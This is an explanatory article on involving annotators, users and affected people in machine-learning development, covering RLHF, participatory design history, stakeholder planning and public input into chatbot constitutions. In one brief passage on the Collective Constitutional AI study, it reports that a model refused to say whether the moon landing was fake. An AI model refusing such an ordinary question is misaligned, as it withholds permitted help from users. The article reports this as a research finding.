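# Involving annotators, users and affected people in machine-learning development

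## How human judgement enters a machine-learning system

Machine learning is a way of building software that derives its rules from examples, so nobody has to write out what makes a comment abusive or a tumour malignant. People collect many examples, attach an answer to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match most of those answers. The model can then produce answers for cases that nobody has looked at. Its quality depends on the examples and answers that people chose. Involving annotators, users and affected people in development, which researchers also call participatory machine learning or participatory AI, means giving people other than the project's engineers and managers a part in those choices.

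In a hypothetical case, a company that runs a large public forum wants a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, to flag abusive comments. The forum's moderators will review the flagged comments and decide what to remove. Posters write the comments and may have some of them removed. Other people are targets of the abuse, including some who have never opened an account, such as a local councillor whom commenters threaten by name. To get training examples, the company hires annotators through an outside firm to read old comments and mark which ones are abusive.

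Annotators, users and affected people are all stakeholders, a term that covers anyone who builds a system, labels data for it, uses it or is affected by it. The engineering standard ISO 15288 defines stakeholders as having "a right, share, claim, or interest in a system". Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) quote this definition in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, and count engineers, lawyers and management as internal stakeholders, and users, affected individuals and outside auditors as external ones.

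An annotator is a person who labels data or rates a model's outputs, for pay or as a volunteer; many papers use the term "rater". A user operates the system or the product around it, so on the forum both moderators and posters are users. The councillor is an affected non-user, someone who does not operate the system but is affected by it. Companies mostly hear from people through the product, but someone without an account cannot use its report button and does not appear in its usage statistics. The roles also overlap, since an annotator may have been a target of the kind of abuse she labels.

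### The development cycle

Machine-learning teams choose a problem, collect and label data, train and test a model, then release and monitor it. Textbooks present these stages as a linear sequence, but *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams routinely return to earlier stages because of training results, and how teams that start from a ready-made model go through further loops to adapt it.

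Managers usually choose the problem, with engineers advising on what is feasible. On the forum, managers decide whether to define abuse as a single comment or as a campaign against one person, whether the classifier deletes comments or only queues them for a moderator, and whether the company needs a classifier at all. These decisions are hard to correct later. If the project defines abuse comment by comment, even careful labelling will not produce a model that recognises a hundred individually mild messages to the same person as abuse.

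Engineers then collect data, and they tend to use what is at hand. They might use comments that users reported in the past, but these include too little of the abuse whose targets gave up reporting. Most criticism of datasets has focused on their contents. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues (2020) proposed also studying how datasets came to be made, and asking whose values influenced the choice of what to collect. The people whose forum comments are collected have no part in that choice and often aren't told about it.

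Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) found that annotators have less room for their own judgement when labelling data than one might expect. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, they spent several weeks at two firms that label images for clients, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners. Earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to annotators' personal outlook. Miceli and her colleagues saw clients turn their own needs into instructions, which managers passed down to annotators, and saw people at the firms treat the resulting categories as a technical matter. They chose firms with traditional hierarchies because they expected labelling decisions to be easier to trace there. The chain of command may therefore be looser on crowdsourcing platforms, where individuals pick up small tasks online, although someone still writes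 the instructions.

This stage produces a set of labels. A label is the answer an annotator gives about one item, such as a comment. Projects often ask several people about each item and keep only the majority label, the answer most of them gave. If three out of five say yes and two say no, the dataset records "yes", just as it would if all five had agreed. The alternative is to keep disaggregated labels, which means storing each annotator's answer separately with a persistent anonymous number for that person. A project can still compute the majority from these later, but it cannot recover individual answers if it kept only the majority. The two dissenters may have been careless, or they may have known something the other three did not, and only the separate records make it possible to check whether the same people dissent on the same kind of item.

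Engineers choose the type of model and the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to improve. The objective contains further judgements, such as how bad it is to miss a threat compared with flagging a joke. The engineers then test the model by running it on labelled items they kept out of training and counting how often its output matches the label. The annotators' majority therefore sets the standard of correctness in both training and testing. If most of them miss a slur that only its targets recognise, the model can repeat the mistake and still score well.

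At release, managers set the score above which a comment goes into the moderators' queue, and they decide whether a poster can appeal. Moderators then judge real cases, but only the comments that reach them. Users' judgement first enters during monitoring, through complaints, appeals and behaviour that the team records and interprets. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that people who click through websites or solve picture puzzles to prove they are human are already working on machine-learning systems, often without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

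Projects that set out to involve people do so more at some stages of development than at others. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 such projects and records every stage at which public documents report participation. Of these, 85 projects involved people in problem formulation, 57 in evaluation and 37 in data collection, but only 16 did so in model training and 9 in model development. The figure for problem formulation seems to conflict with *Co-Producing AI*, a review of earlier work in which experts usually define the problem. However, the catalogue includes only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, and it leans towards those with English- or German-language web pages. Even these comparatively ambitious projects rarely involve outsiders in building the model.

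### How preferences shape a chatbot

The forum's classifier is trained on comments labelled by category, but a chatbot's developers need a looser kind of judgement because a question can have many acceptable answers. They start from a language model, which they have trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Annotators then compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use the records of these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones, and usually so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely an annotator is to pick the higher-scoring answer. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring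 kinds of answer more likely, so the annotators' choices also affect answers to questions that no annotator saw. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Someone has to decide who the annotators are, what instructions they get, how to check their work, and whether to preserve their disagreements or average them out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) ties these decisions to whether the designer treats annotators as extensions of the designer, sources of evidence, or holders of authority. An annotator's disagreement with the designer is an error in the first case, a data point in the second, and a vote in the third.

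All of this assumes that the annotator had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, citing decades of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of which annotators to keep can therefore change the verdict, though the flips alone do not establish that the removed annotators had no real opinions.

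### Where the idea of involvement comes from

Workers and researchers in Scandinavia developed participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it, in the 1970s. They were responding to the arrival of computers in factories and offices, and to fears that the machines would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to examine the new technology from the workers' side. Its project from 1971 to 1973 produced textbooks, training programmes and the first "technology agreements", in which unions negotiated rights over technological change. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) traces this history through Swedish and Danish successors that also started from the conflict between workers and employers and tried to strengthen the weaker side.

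Researchers in the next generation of projects wanted to build alternative technology as well as bargain over what vendors sold. In UTOPIA (1981–84), researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union designed tools for newspaper page make-up. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the printers to work with, so the researchers switched to mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and laser printer and large drawings for the screens. The printers could then demonstrate their craft by doing it. A vendor built a pilot system from the specification but ran short of capital before it had a commercial product. More seriously, Bjerknes and Bratteteig object that the project served the members of one union. They found little benefit in it for the women who typed journalists' copy into the machines, whose jobs the same technology would change. In their view, the project helped graphical workers at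 the expense of women and unskilled men.

*Transforming Society by Transforming Technology* (Asaro, 2000) distinguishes the British and Scandinavian traditions of participation from Joint Application Design, an American method that brings users and developers together in structured workshops. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), large US firms adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve products and save time and money, and it was very unlikely to empower the people who took part.

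User-centred design and agile development, which most software teams would recognise today, are closer to this commercial line. User-centred design owes much to three principles that John Gould and Clayton Lewis published in 1985: study users and their tasks early, measure how people perform with prototypes, and redesign repeatedly. Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, argues that these were after-the-fact generalisations, with few convincing examples of the first two in practice. Agile development, which works in short cycles with frequent releases, dates from a manifesto of 2001. The first principle behind it is to satisfy the customer, and another is for business people and developers to work together daily. Kallina and colleagues observe that methods with these aims bring in people who pay for a product or use its interface, and the councillor does neither.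 Their own survey of practitioners found that commercial priorities still dominated.

AI research largely missed these earlier waves. According to Birhane and colleagues, this changed with the shift to systems that need enormous amounts of human-made data. The builders of ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern image recognition, used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to filter and check some 14 million pictures. This was participation on a huge scale, but the workers had no say in what the collection was for. As evidence accumulated of harm from automated decisions in criminal justice, health care and hiring, critics began asking for a different kind of participation. Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020) organised a workshop, *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. It started from the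 complaint that designers have far more power over a system than the people it affects. Sloane and colleagues responded to its call for papers with a warning against "participation-washing", which means presenting shallow or exploitative involvement as if it gave people a say.

In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue for reviving the Scandinavian approach, but concede that no community process can realistically influence the training of general-purpose models that cost more than a billion dollars. They expect it to have the most influence on systems that developers build on top of such models for a particular group or trade.

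### Two reasons for involving people

The Scandinavian literature gives three reasons for user participation: it improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it reduces resistance by giving people realistic expectations, and it extends democracy at work. Gregory (2003) notes in *Scandinavian Approaches to Participatory Design* that the first two appear in many approaches to software, while the third is rooted in Scandinavian politics and law. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for AI, between the instrumental motive that participation leads to better outcomes and the normative motive that including the people a technology may affect is right in itself.

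A team can hold both the instrumental and the normative view, and up to a point they lead to the same decisions. Suppose targets of abuse tell the forum's team to keep a record of threats, because they need them as evidence for the police. A team that wants a better system (the instrumental view) will welcome this advice, and so will one that wants a fairer distribution of power (the normative view). Now suppose that keeping the evidence is expensive and does nothing for the classifier's accuracy. On the instrumental view, the team may decline the request once it has considered it. On the normative view, the targets have a claim on the decision whether or not their advice improves the product, and listening to them does not satisfy that claim. They need decision authority, which is the power to change what the team builds. Bjerknes and Bratteteig make a similar distinction between participation,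 which is involvement in the work, and influence, which is power over design decisions.

The two reasons for involving people also affect whom a team invites. A team that wants better labels can stop inviting people once new participants add no new information, and it may prefer a few experienced moderators to many posters. Neither choice makes sense if the purpose is to share power, because people still have a claim to be heard when somebody else has already made the same point.

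Both reasons are more complicated than they sound. Delgado and colleagues remark that "better" can mean closer to what stakeholders value or more profitable and legitimizing for the designers, and these may conflict. Sharing power raises the question of who receives it, which the typists in the newspaper project had reason to ask. If the forum's company let its moderators vote on which comments the classifier flags, they might well vote for a shorter queue, and the councillor would still have no say.

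## Deciding whom to involve and how much say they have

A team can settle who gets a say before it collects any data. It lists the groups of people the system will affect and estimates the effect on each. It then decides at which stage each group will be involved and writes down which decisions that group can change. Without the written record, nobody can check afterwards whether a group's involvement made a difference.

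### Listing people, effects and decisions

ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI System Project* (2025), a draft guide, recommends that teams treat any stakeholder list they draw up in-house as incomplete and keep it open to additions. It arranges stakeholders in rings, from the development team at the centre to society at the edge. For the forum, the inner rings hold the engineers, moderators and annotators, and the outer rings hold the councillor and the voters she represents, who would lose their representative if threats drove her out of office. The guide also has teams record each stakeholder's influence to help set priorities. This needs care, because ranking people by influence would put the forum's advertisers ahead of a councillor who has no account.

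Teams also tend to miss people they cannot easily reach. Kallina and Singh interviewed practitioners in companies and other organisations for a process framework published in 2024. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of those practitioners said their samples were not inclusive, and that they found some groups hard to identify or contact. Teams can partly remedy this with little effort by asking everyone on the list who is missing from it.

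For each group, the team then notes what could go wrong, how bad it would be for one person, how many people it could happen to and whether anyone could undo it. If the classifier removes a joke, the poster can appeal and get it back, but if it scores a threat as harmless and no moderator sees it, an appeal won't help the person who received it. These estimates are rough before release, but they keep the team from deciding every question in the posters' favour just because there are so many of them.

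A group has to join before the team takes the decision that affects it most, so targets of abuse join before anyone defines abuse, and posters join before the company writes its appeal rules. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), gives similar advice. It starts with a purpose that organisers and participants share, because the choice of people, timing and method depends on it. Before the engagement begins, organisers also state what they cannot change, so that people can decide whether to take part. Afterwards they report what resulted from the input, including where they put other priorities first. On the forum, managers might announce that they will not move the launch date, that targets of abuse can veto the definition of abuse, and that posters can advise on how strict the classifier should be but cannot set the level.

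### Degrees of say

People's say can range from being asked for an opinion to making the decision. Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods.

The bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder is manipulation, in which officials use an advisory board to win support for their own plans. The second is therapy, in which they respond to complaints by trying to cure the people who complain. Arnstein called both of these nonparticipation. She called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism. Officials who consult people can ignore what they hear, and officials who placate them offer a few seats on a board but keep the right to decide. Citizens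 hold real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Partners can negotiate with officials, and on the two highest rungs citizens have a majority of the seats or run the programme themselves.

Arnstein's cases teach more than the diagram. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white spent an hour discussing six small playgrounds, four of which the city planned to put in the white part. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land and costs, and the residents endorsed the plan. An engineer could get a panel of forum users to approve a plan in the same way, by lecturing them on training objectives.

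Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. One of her cases also suggests that a programme's rung does not determine its outcome. Planners in Denver believed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents were only consulted, with no assurance beforehand that they would have any influence, yet they changed the plan and corrected the planners' understanding of the problem.

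Delgado and colleagues built a comparable scheme for AI from nine traditions of participation, including participatory design and the mathematical study of voting. They ask why a project needs participation, what participants can influence, who takes part and in what form. For each question they distinguish four modes, in which designers consult stakeholders, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. The forum's team consults users if it polls them on how strict the filter should be. It includes them if they debate settings the team has already picked, and it collaborates with them if they draft definitions of abuse for the company to choose from. Users own the process if they also design the procedure and make the final decision. A project may score high on one question and low on another, for instance if it invites a very broad group but lets them decide little. Unlike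 Arnstein, who equates participation with citizen power, Delgado and colleagues do not assume that every project should aim for ownership.

### What participants have been able to decide

Delgado and colleagues applied their scheme to 80 research papers about AI projects with participatory methods. All 80 projects involved people in designing the user interface. Only 8 gave them input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds, and only 8 involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. In 68, people took part by giving their preferences or values through surveys, interviews or role play, and 57 of those projects asked them only once. No project let participants rule out AI, partly because of how the papers were selected. A team persuaded not to use AI would probably not have written a paper about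 designing an AI system.

These figures probably reflect ordinary research practice better than the more encouraging ones in Mushkani's catalogue, which selects cases for documented influence. Both collections rely on published accounts, so they leave out work that companies don't publish.

Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, each of whom had co-written one of the papers. Many wanted to give participants more power but were constrained by deadlines, budgets and performance targets from above. They could often discuss with stakeholders how to deploy AI, but not whether to. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Kallina and colleagues found similar commercial priorities behind most involvement in companies.

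Some teams saved time by using substitutes for the people they wanted to involve. They asked teachers to play the part of children, or recruited colleagues from a similar background. Others trained a model on a few participants' choices and used its predictions in place of their votes. An interviewee who had worked this way found that many participants' priorities changed a lot during the exercise, because comparing cases made them think about poverty and other people's needs. Predictions based on their first answers would have reflected priorities they no longer held.

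### People who never agreed to take part

The participants in those workshops at least knew they were participating. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, studied people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one, such as internet users whose posts become training data. They interviewed 12 people, split equally among researchers, developers, activists and data workers.

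Ajmani and her colleagues propose a three-rung ladder of informedness, consent and agency. Informed people know enough to decide whether to take part. Consent requires a real chance to refuse, and agency is the capacity to shape what comes of one's contribution. Each rung requires the ones below it.

The interviews yielded three archetypes. One, the reluctant data contributor, would withdraw if she could. Sabrina (all names are pseudonyms), a volunteer moderator, knew her work was helping to train language models, but she could stop only by leaving a community she cared about. Fiona, a paid moderator, took a job that her employer said might be "slightly challenging", then ended up watching videos of the war in her home country. She did not realise her work was training an AI system.

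The activist fights for other people to be informed, asked for consent and given agency, often with little support. Katie labelled images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, until a set of border-crossing photographs made her ask what the labels were for. She had always been free to refuse the task, but had no reason to while she didn't know its purpose. The well-intentioned practitioner is a researcher or developer who tries to do the same for participants. They can explain a study to a few dozen volunteers, but not to everyone whose writing goes into a training set.

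The study cannot show how common reluctance is, because Ajmani and her colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, where people with strong views about AI are easy to find. One annotator, Falen, was glad to lend her clinical expertise to a mental-health company, and could turn down any session she found too distressing. The forum's company could easily copy that arrangement for its annotators. It can do less for posters whose old comments it has already collected, but it can tell them it has the comments and let them remove them from the training data.

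### Choosing and reaching people

Organisers of citizens' panels often draw a random sample so that the panel roughly matches the range of views in the population. Participatory design has usually involved the people a decision will affect, especially those who are otherwise left out. The two approaches produce very different panels when a harm is rare and severe. Suppose one forum user in 200 receives repeated threats. A random panel of 100 users then has about a 61% chance of including none of them, and it can never include a councillor who is threatened on the forum but has no account. If the team invites only targets of abuse, it will not learn how many ordinary posters object to a strict filter. The team needs people who receive threats to help define what counts as one, but a random sample is better for milder questions, such as whether to hide swearing by default.

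Kim and colleagues examined 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers about how they found participants. The projects mostly recruited through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and the researchers usually made the first approach. Interviewees explained that a good partner organisation already has people's trust and knows how to reach them, but also has its own agenda and limited time. All five relied heavily on personal contacts. One interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Another interviewee made cold calls anyway, because people in their own network tended to have the same interests. Kim and colleagues interviewed researchers they already knew of and no community groups, so the study lacks the organisations' perspective.

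An organisation can protect people who would rather not describe the threats against them in a company's meeting room by speaking for them, but it may do so without their agreement. Arnstein's test was whether representatives answer to a constituency. Officials could easily outvote a few "worthy" residents they had picked for a board themselves. If the forum's team works with a charity for victims of online abuse, it should find out who chose the charity's spokesperson and separately ask some victims whether they agree with the charity's position.

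People who join early can influence more decisions, but they need to know what the options are. Arnstein described surveys in which poor women kept asking for playgrounds, mostly without knowing that a free health insurance plan might have been possible. Forum users could likewise ask for a better swear-word filter because nobody has told them that software can look for campaigns against one person. Joining late gives people something concrete to judge, but by then most of the choices have been made. One researcher in Kim and colleagues' study saw a project collapse just before deployment, although the head of the partner charity had been enthusiastic at the start. In hindsight, the researcher thought the charity should have attended many more meetings, including technical ones. It is better to involve the same people twice, first with real options before the team decides which problem to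 work on, and again when there is a prototype.

Payment affects who can afford to come. Arnstein quoted a woman who complained that the surveyor got $3 an hour while her own washing went undone, and in some neighbourhoods residents had begun to demand a fee for interviews. An interviewee in the recruitment study added that the partner organisation and its staff also need money for coordinating. But payment can also be used to silence people. Arnstein reported that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant black leaders to muzzle them. The forum's company should pay people for their time regardless of what they say, and leave them free to criticise the product in public.

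### When participation serves as cover

People may lend legitimacy to a decision a company has already made, even if it pays them well and listens to them politely. Birhane and colleagues find a precedent in British colonial rule in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so made obedience look like participation in government. They see a commercial form of the same danger in AI. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to build machine translation for African languages that earlier research had neglected. Companies could use the shared results to make profitable products, give little back and become the recognised authorities on those languages. Controlling a project, as these volunteers did, is therefore not enough if others can take what it produces.

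Birhane and colleagues also argue that a private consultation cannot replace a democratic decision. Citizens have a right to hold their government to account, while a company's panel has only the powers the company gives it. If the forum wanted to pass flagged comments to the police automatically, a vote by a users' panel would not make that legitimate.

Some practitioners told Delgado and colleagues that limited participation is better than none. The researchers reject this as a general rule because participation can exploit the people who take part, strengthen those who are already powerful, or displace more substantial participation. But the practitioners are right when the input can still change something. For example, two hours with targets of abuse might reveal that the report form shows their names to the person they are reporting, which an engineer could fix the same week.

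Tina Park, who leads inclusive research at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops industry guidance, accepts much of the criticism. Park's *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for More Inclusive AI* warns that engagement can become "ethics-washing", but treats the limits of engagement as a reason to define proper involvement more clearly. ECNL's rule about stating constraints in advance is one attempt to do this. In 2023 and 2024 ECNL tested its framework with the chat platform Discord, whose engineers were building models to flag abuse and harassment. ECNL attributes the pilot's success largely to support from senior managers and direct contact with the engineers, which gave it opportunities to influence the design. However, ECNL was judging its own method, and it reports opportunities to influence the design, not authority over it.

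If nothing can change, a company should not consult people. Consultation would take up their time and leave the company with evidence that it had listened. The company can instead tell them what it has decided and why, and give them a way to complain. On Arnstein's ladder this is informing, one rung below consultation, but it does not mislead anyone. Managers can use this approach as an excuse, because "nothing can change" often means that they would rather not change it. They should record who decided that nothing could change and what would reopen the decision.

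Affected people can also decline. In 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the data with companies, to keep control of the technology built on it. Birhane and colleagues count such refusals as a form of participation. They ask anyone planning a participatory project whether participants can challenge the product's existence, and whether they can withdraw without harm to themselves or their community. Kim and colleagues recommend recording refusals, which may reveal which communities are missing and why.

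### A plan for the forum

Suppose the forum's managers have decided to build a classifier that queues comments for moderators, and they announce that this decision is final. The following plan gives five groups a say in the remaining decisions.

| Group | Main effect | Entry stage | Decision authority | Sign that the involvement was nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | Heavier or lighter workload, repeated exposure to abuse | Problem formulation | Agree the maximum daily queue with managers | Managers raise the maximum after release without a new agreement |
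| Posters | Wrongful removal of comments | Prototype, before release | A randomly drawn panel sets the appeal rules | The panel first sees the rules after the lawyers have approved them |
| Targets of abuse with accounts | Threats that the classifier misses | Problem formulation, and again in testing | Veto the definition of abuse | Objections appear in the minutes, but the definition stays the same and nobody explains why |
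| Affected non-users, such as the councillor | Threats they may not see and cannot report | Problem formulation, with a charity's support | Require a way to report abuse without an account | The company launches the report form but assigns nobody to read the reports |
| Annotators | Distress from reading abuse | Before the labelling instructions are final | Skip any item, and approve changes to the instructions jointly with engineers | Annotators keep reporting the same unclear rule and the instructions never change |

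These powers will conflict. For example, targets may insist on a definition of abuse so broad that it flags more comments than the moderators have agreed to review. Managers could then hire more moderators, let comments wait longer, or ask the targets to accept a narrower definition. The plan has to specify who makes this choice. If managers keep it, both groups only advise on it, and the company should tell them so before the first meeting.

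## Gathering input on what the system should do

Now that the forum's team has settled whom to involve and which decisions each group can change, it has to find out what these people want and turn that into something an engineer can build. A target of abuse may ask the company to take threats more seriously. Before that changes the classifier, somebody has to make choices that the target didn't make: how to define a threat, which example comments to use, and the score above which a comment enters the moderators' queue.

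People will also want incompatible things, so the team needs to set a decision rule, a procedure for settling conflicts, before the answers come in. The rule can be a vote, a veto, a formula, or a named person who decides and gives reasons. Projects often don't set one, and then whoever writes up the results decides which views count.

The main methods differ in how many people they reach and how much the team has to interpret the input. The table gives typical sizes, and a project can combine several methods.

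| Method | People and time | What the team gets | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and workshops | About 5 to 30 people, one to three hours at a time | Reasons, and problems nobody had listed | Engineers choose which remarks to act on |
| Deliberative panels | About 12 to 150 people, over several days | Recommendations from people who have heard the arguments | Organisers steer the result through their choice of question and experts |
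| Surveys with voting on statements | Several hundred to several thousand people, usually under an hour | Statements ranked by support | Vague statements win, and small groups disappear in the totals |
| Choices among modelling options | About 20 to 500 people, from minutes to several sessions | Settings or weights that software can use directly | The team has already decided which options to offer |

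### Interviews, workshops and panels

Interviewers usually ask people about their experiences, record the answers and mark passages that share a theme. In a workshop, a handful of people discuss a problem or try out a mock-up while a facilitator notes where they disagree. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, reviewed 95 participatory AI projects and found that these methods were the most common, with workshops or working groups in 14% of projects and interviews in 12%. They picked projects for variety, so the shares are only a rough guide to how common each method is.

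Conversations can turn up facts that a questionnaire would not have asked about. The councillor might explain that the messages that frighten her most name the street she lives on and contain no insults. But an engineer who hears this could add an address detector, write a new labelling rule or do nothing, and the interview doesn't show which to choose. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* draws on interviews with 18 "participation brokers", who bring outsiders into projects and turn their contributions into inputs for a model. It describes an inherent difficulty in combining messy, contextual information with structured data. The forum's team can catch some mistakes by writing down the rule it took from an interview and asking the councillor whether that is what she meant.

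Small groups also can't show how common a view is, and the views they express depend heavily on who takes part. Mushkani and colleagues held four three-hour workshops in Montréal, with 20 participants in total, while developing their proposal for a participatory development cycle. Participants argued that the communities affected by a system's results should hold decision rights. One added that monthly meetings were feasible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Of the 20, nine were primarily researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates, so the argument for community decision rights came largely from professionals.

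Deliberative panels, such as citizens' juries and the larger citizens' assemblies, give people time to change their minds. Members, usually drawn at random, hear evidence, question experts and affected people, argue in small groups, then agree or vote on recommendations. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to deliberative theory, which emerged in reaction to more mechanical ways of adding up preferences. Panels suit questions on which most people have no settled view, such as whether the forum should hide a comment while its author appeals.

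A panel is expensive per person, and its organisers strongly influence what its members hear. It can also hide disagreement that the company should know about. Cooper (2025), in *Reimagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development*, argues that large systems need less consensus-seeking and more contestation, in which people with a shared concern organise and challenge the developer. A panel can allow some contestation by publishing a minority report with its recommendations. It still needs a threshold for adopting recommendations, and the company has to commit in advance to what it will do with them.

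### Voting on statements

On the online survey platform Polis, participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The software then groups people who vote alike.

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a language model does part of the annotators' job in RLHF. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method is more transparent than RLHF because the public can read and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

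A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. This produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant to a constitution, which left 275 statements. The training method also limited what the public could ask for, since one of the removed statements asked the AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

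To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. The software had sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, it estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two:

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose everyone in group A agrees with a statement but only half of group B does. If A is twice as large as B, 83% of all participants agree, yet the score is only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which gave a cut-off score of about 0.72. They chose that number to make the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk of training problems, though they acknowledge that there was no true reference point. They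 then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because the multiplication gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto. But the software forms groups from voting patterns, and a minority too small to form its own group doesn't get this protection. The software would probably assign the few forum users who receive repeated threats to whichever large group they otherwise voted with.

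The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that looks for stereotypes in answers to ambiguous questions.

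Paid raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of head-to-head comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant. The public model's answers to political survey questions were also 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. But when they asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model refused to answer.

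These tests show that changing the constitution changed the model's behaviour. They do not measure whether the model follows each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. They also do not show whether the 1,002 participants would have liked the result, since the raters were other people.

The project had a rule for deciding which statements entered the constitution, and the researchers published the data behind it. It had no rule for what to do when two principles conflict in a particular answer, and left such trade-offs to the model. Participants had not discussed these trade-offs either, because they could vote on each other's statements but not talk to each other. For the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points, but much of this agreement may come from how general the statements were. For example, most forum users would agree that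 the classifier should flag threats but disagree about whether "someone should shut her up" is a threat.

### Ranking a company's answers

Concrete cases bring out this sort of disagreement. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public exercise on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The exercise was built around such cases and followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

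OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared its rankings with the participants', so participants didn't have to read the Spec.

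Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret as approval of the Spec because some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

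OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method can handle far more responses, but the researcher noticed things it did not, for example that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

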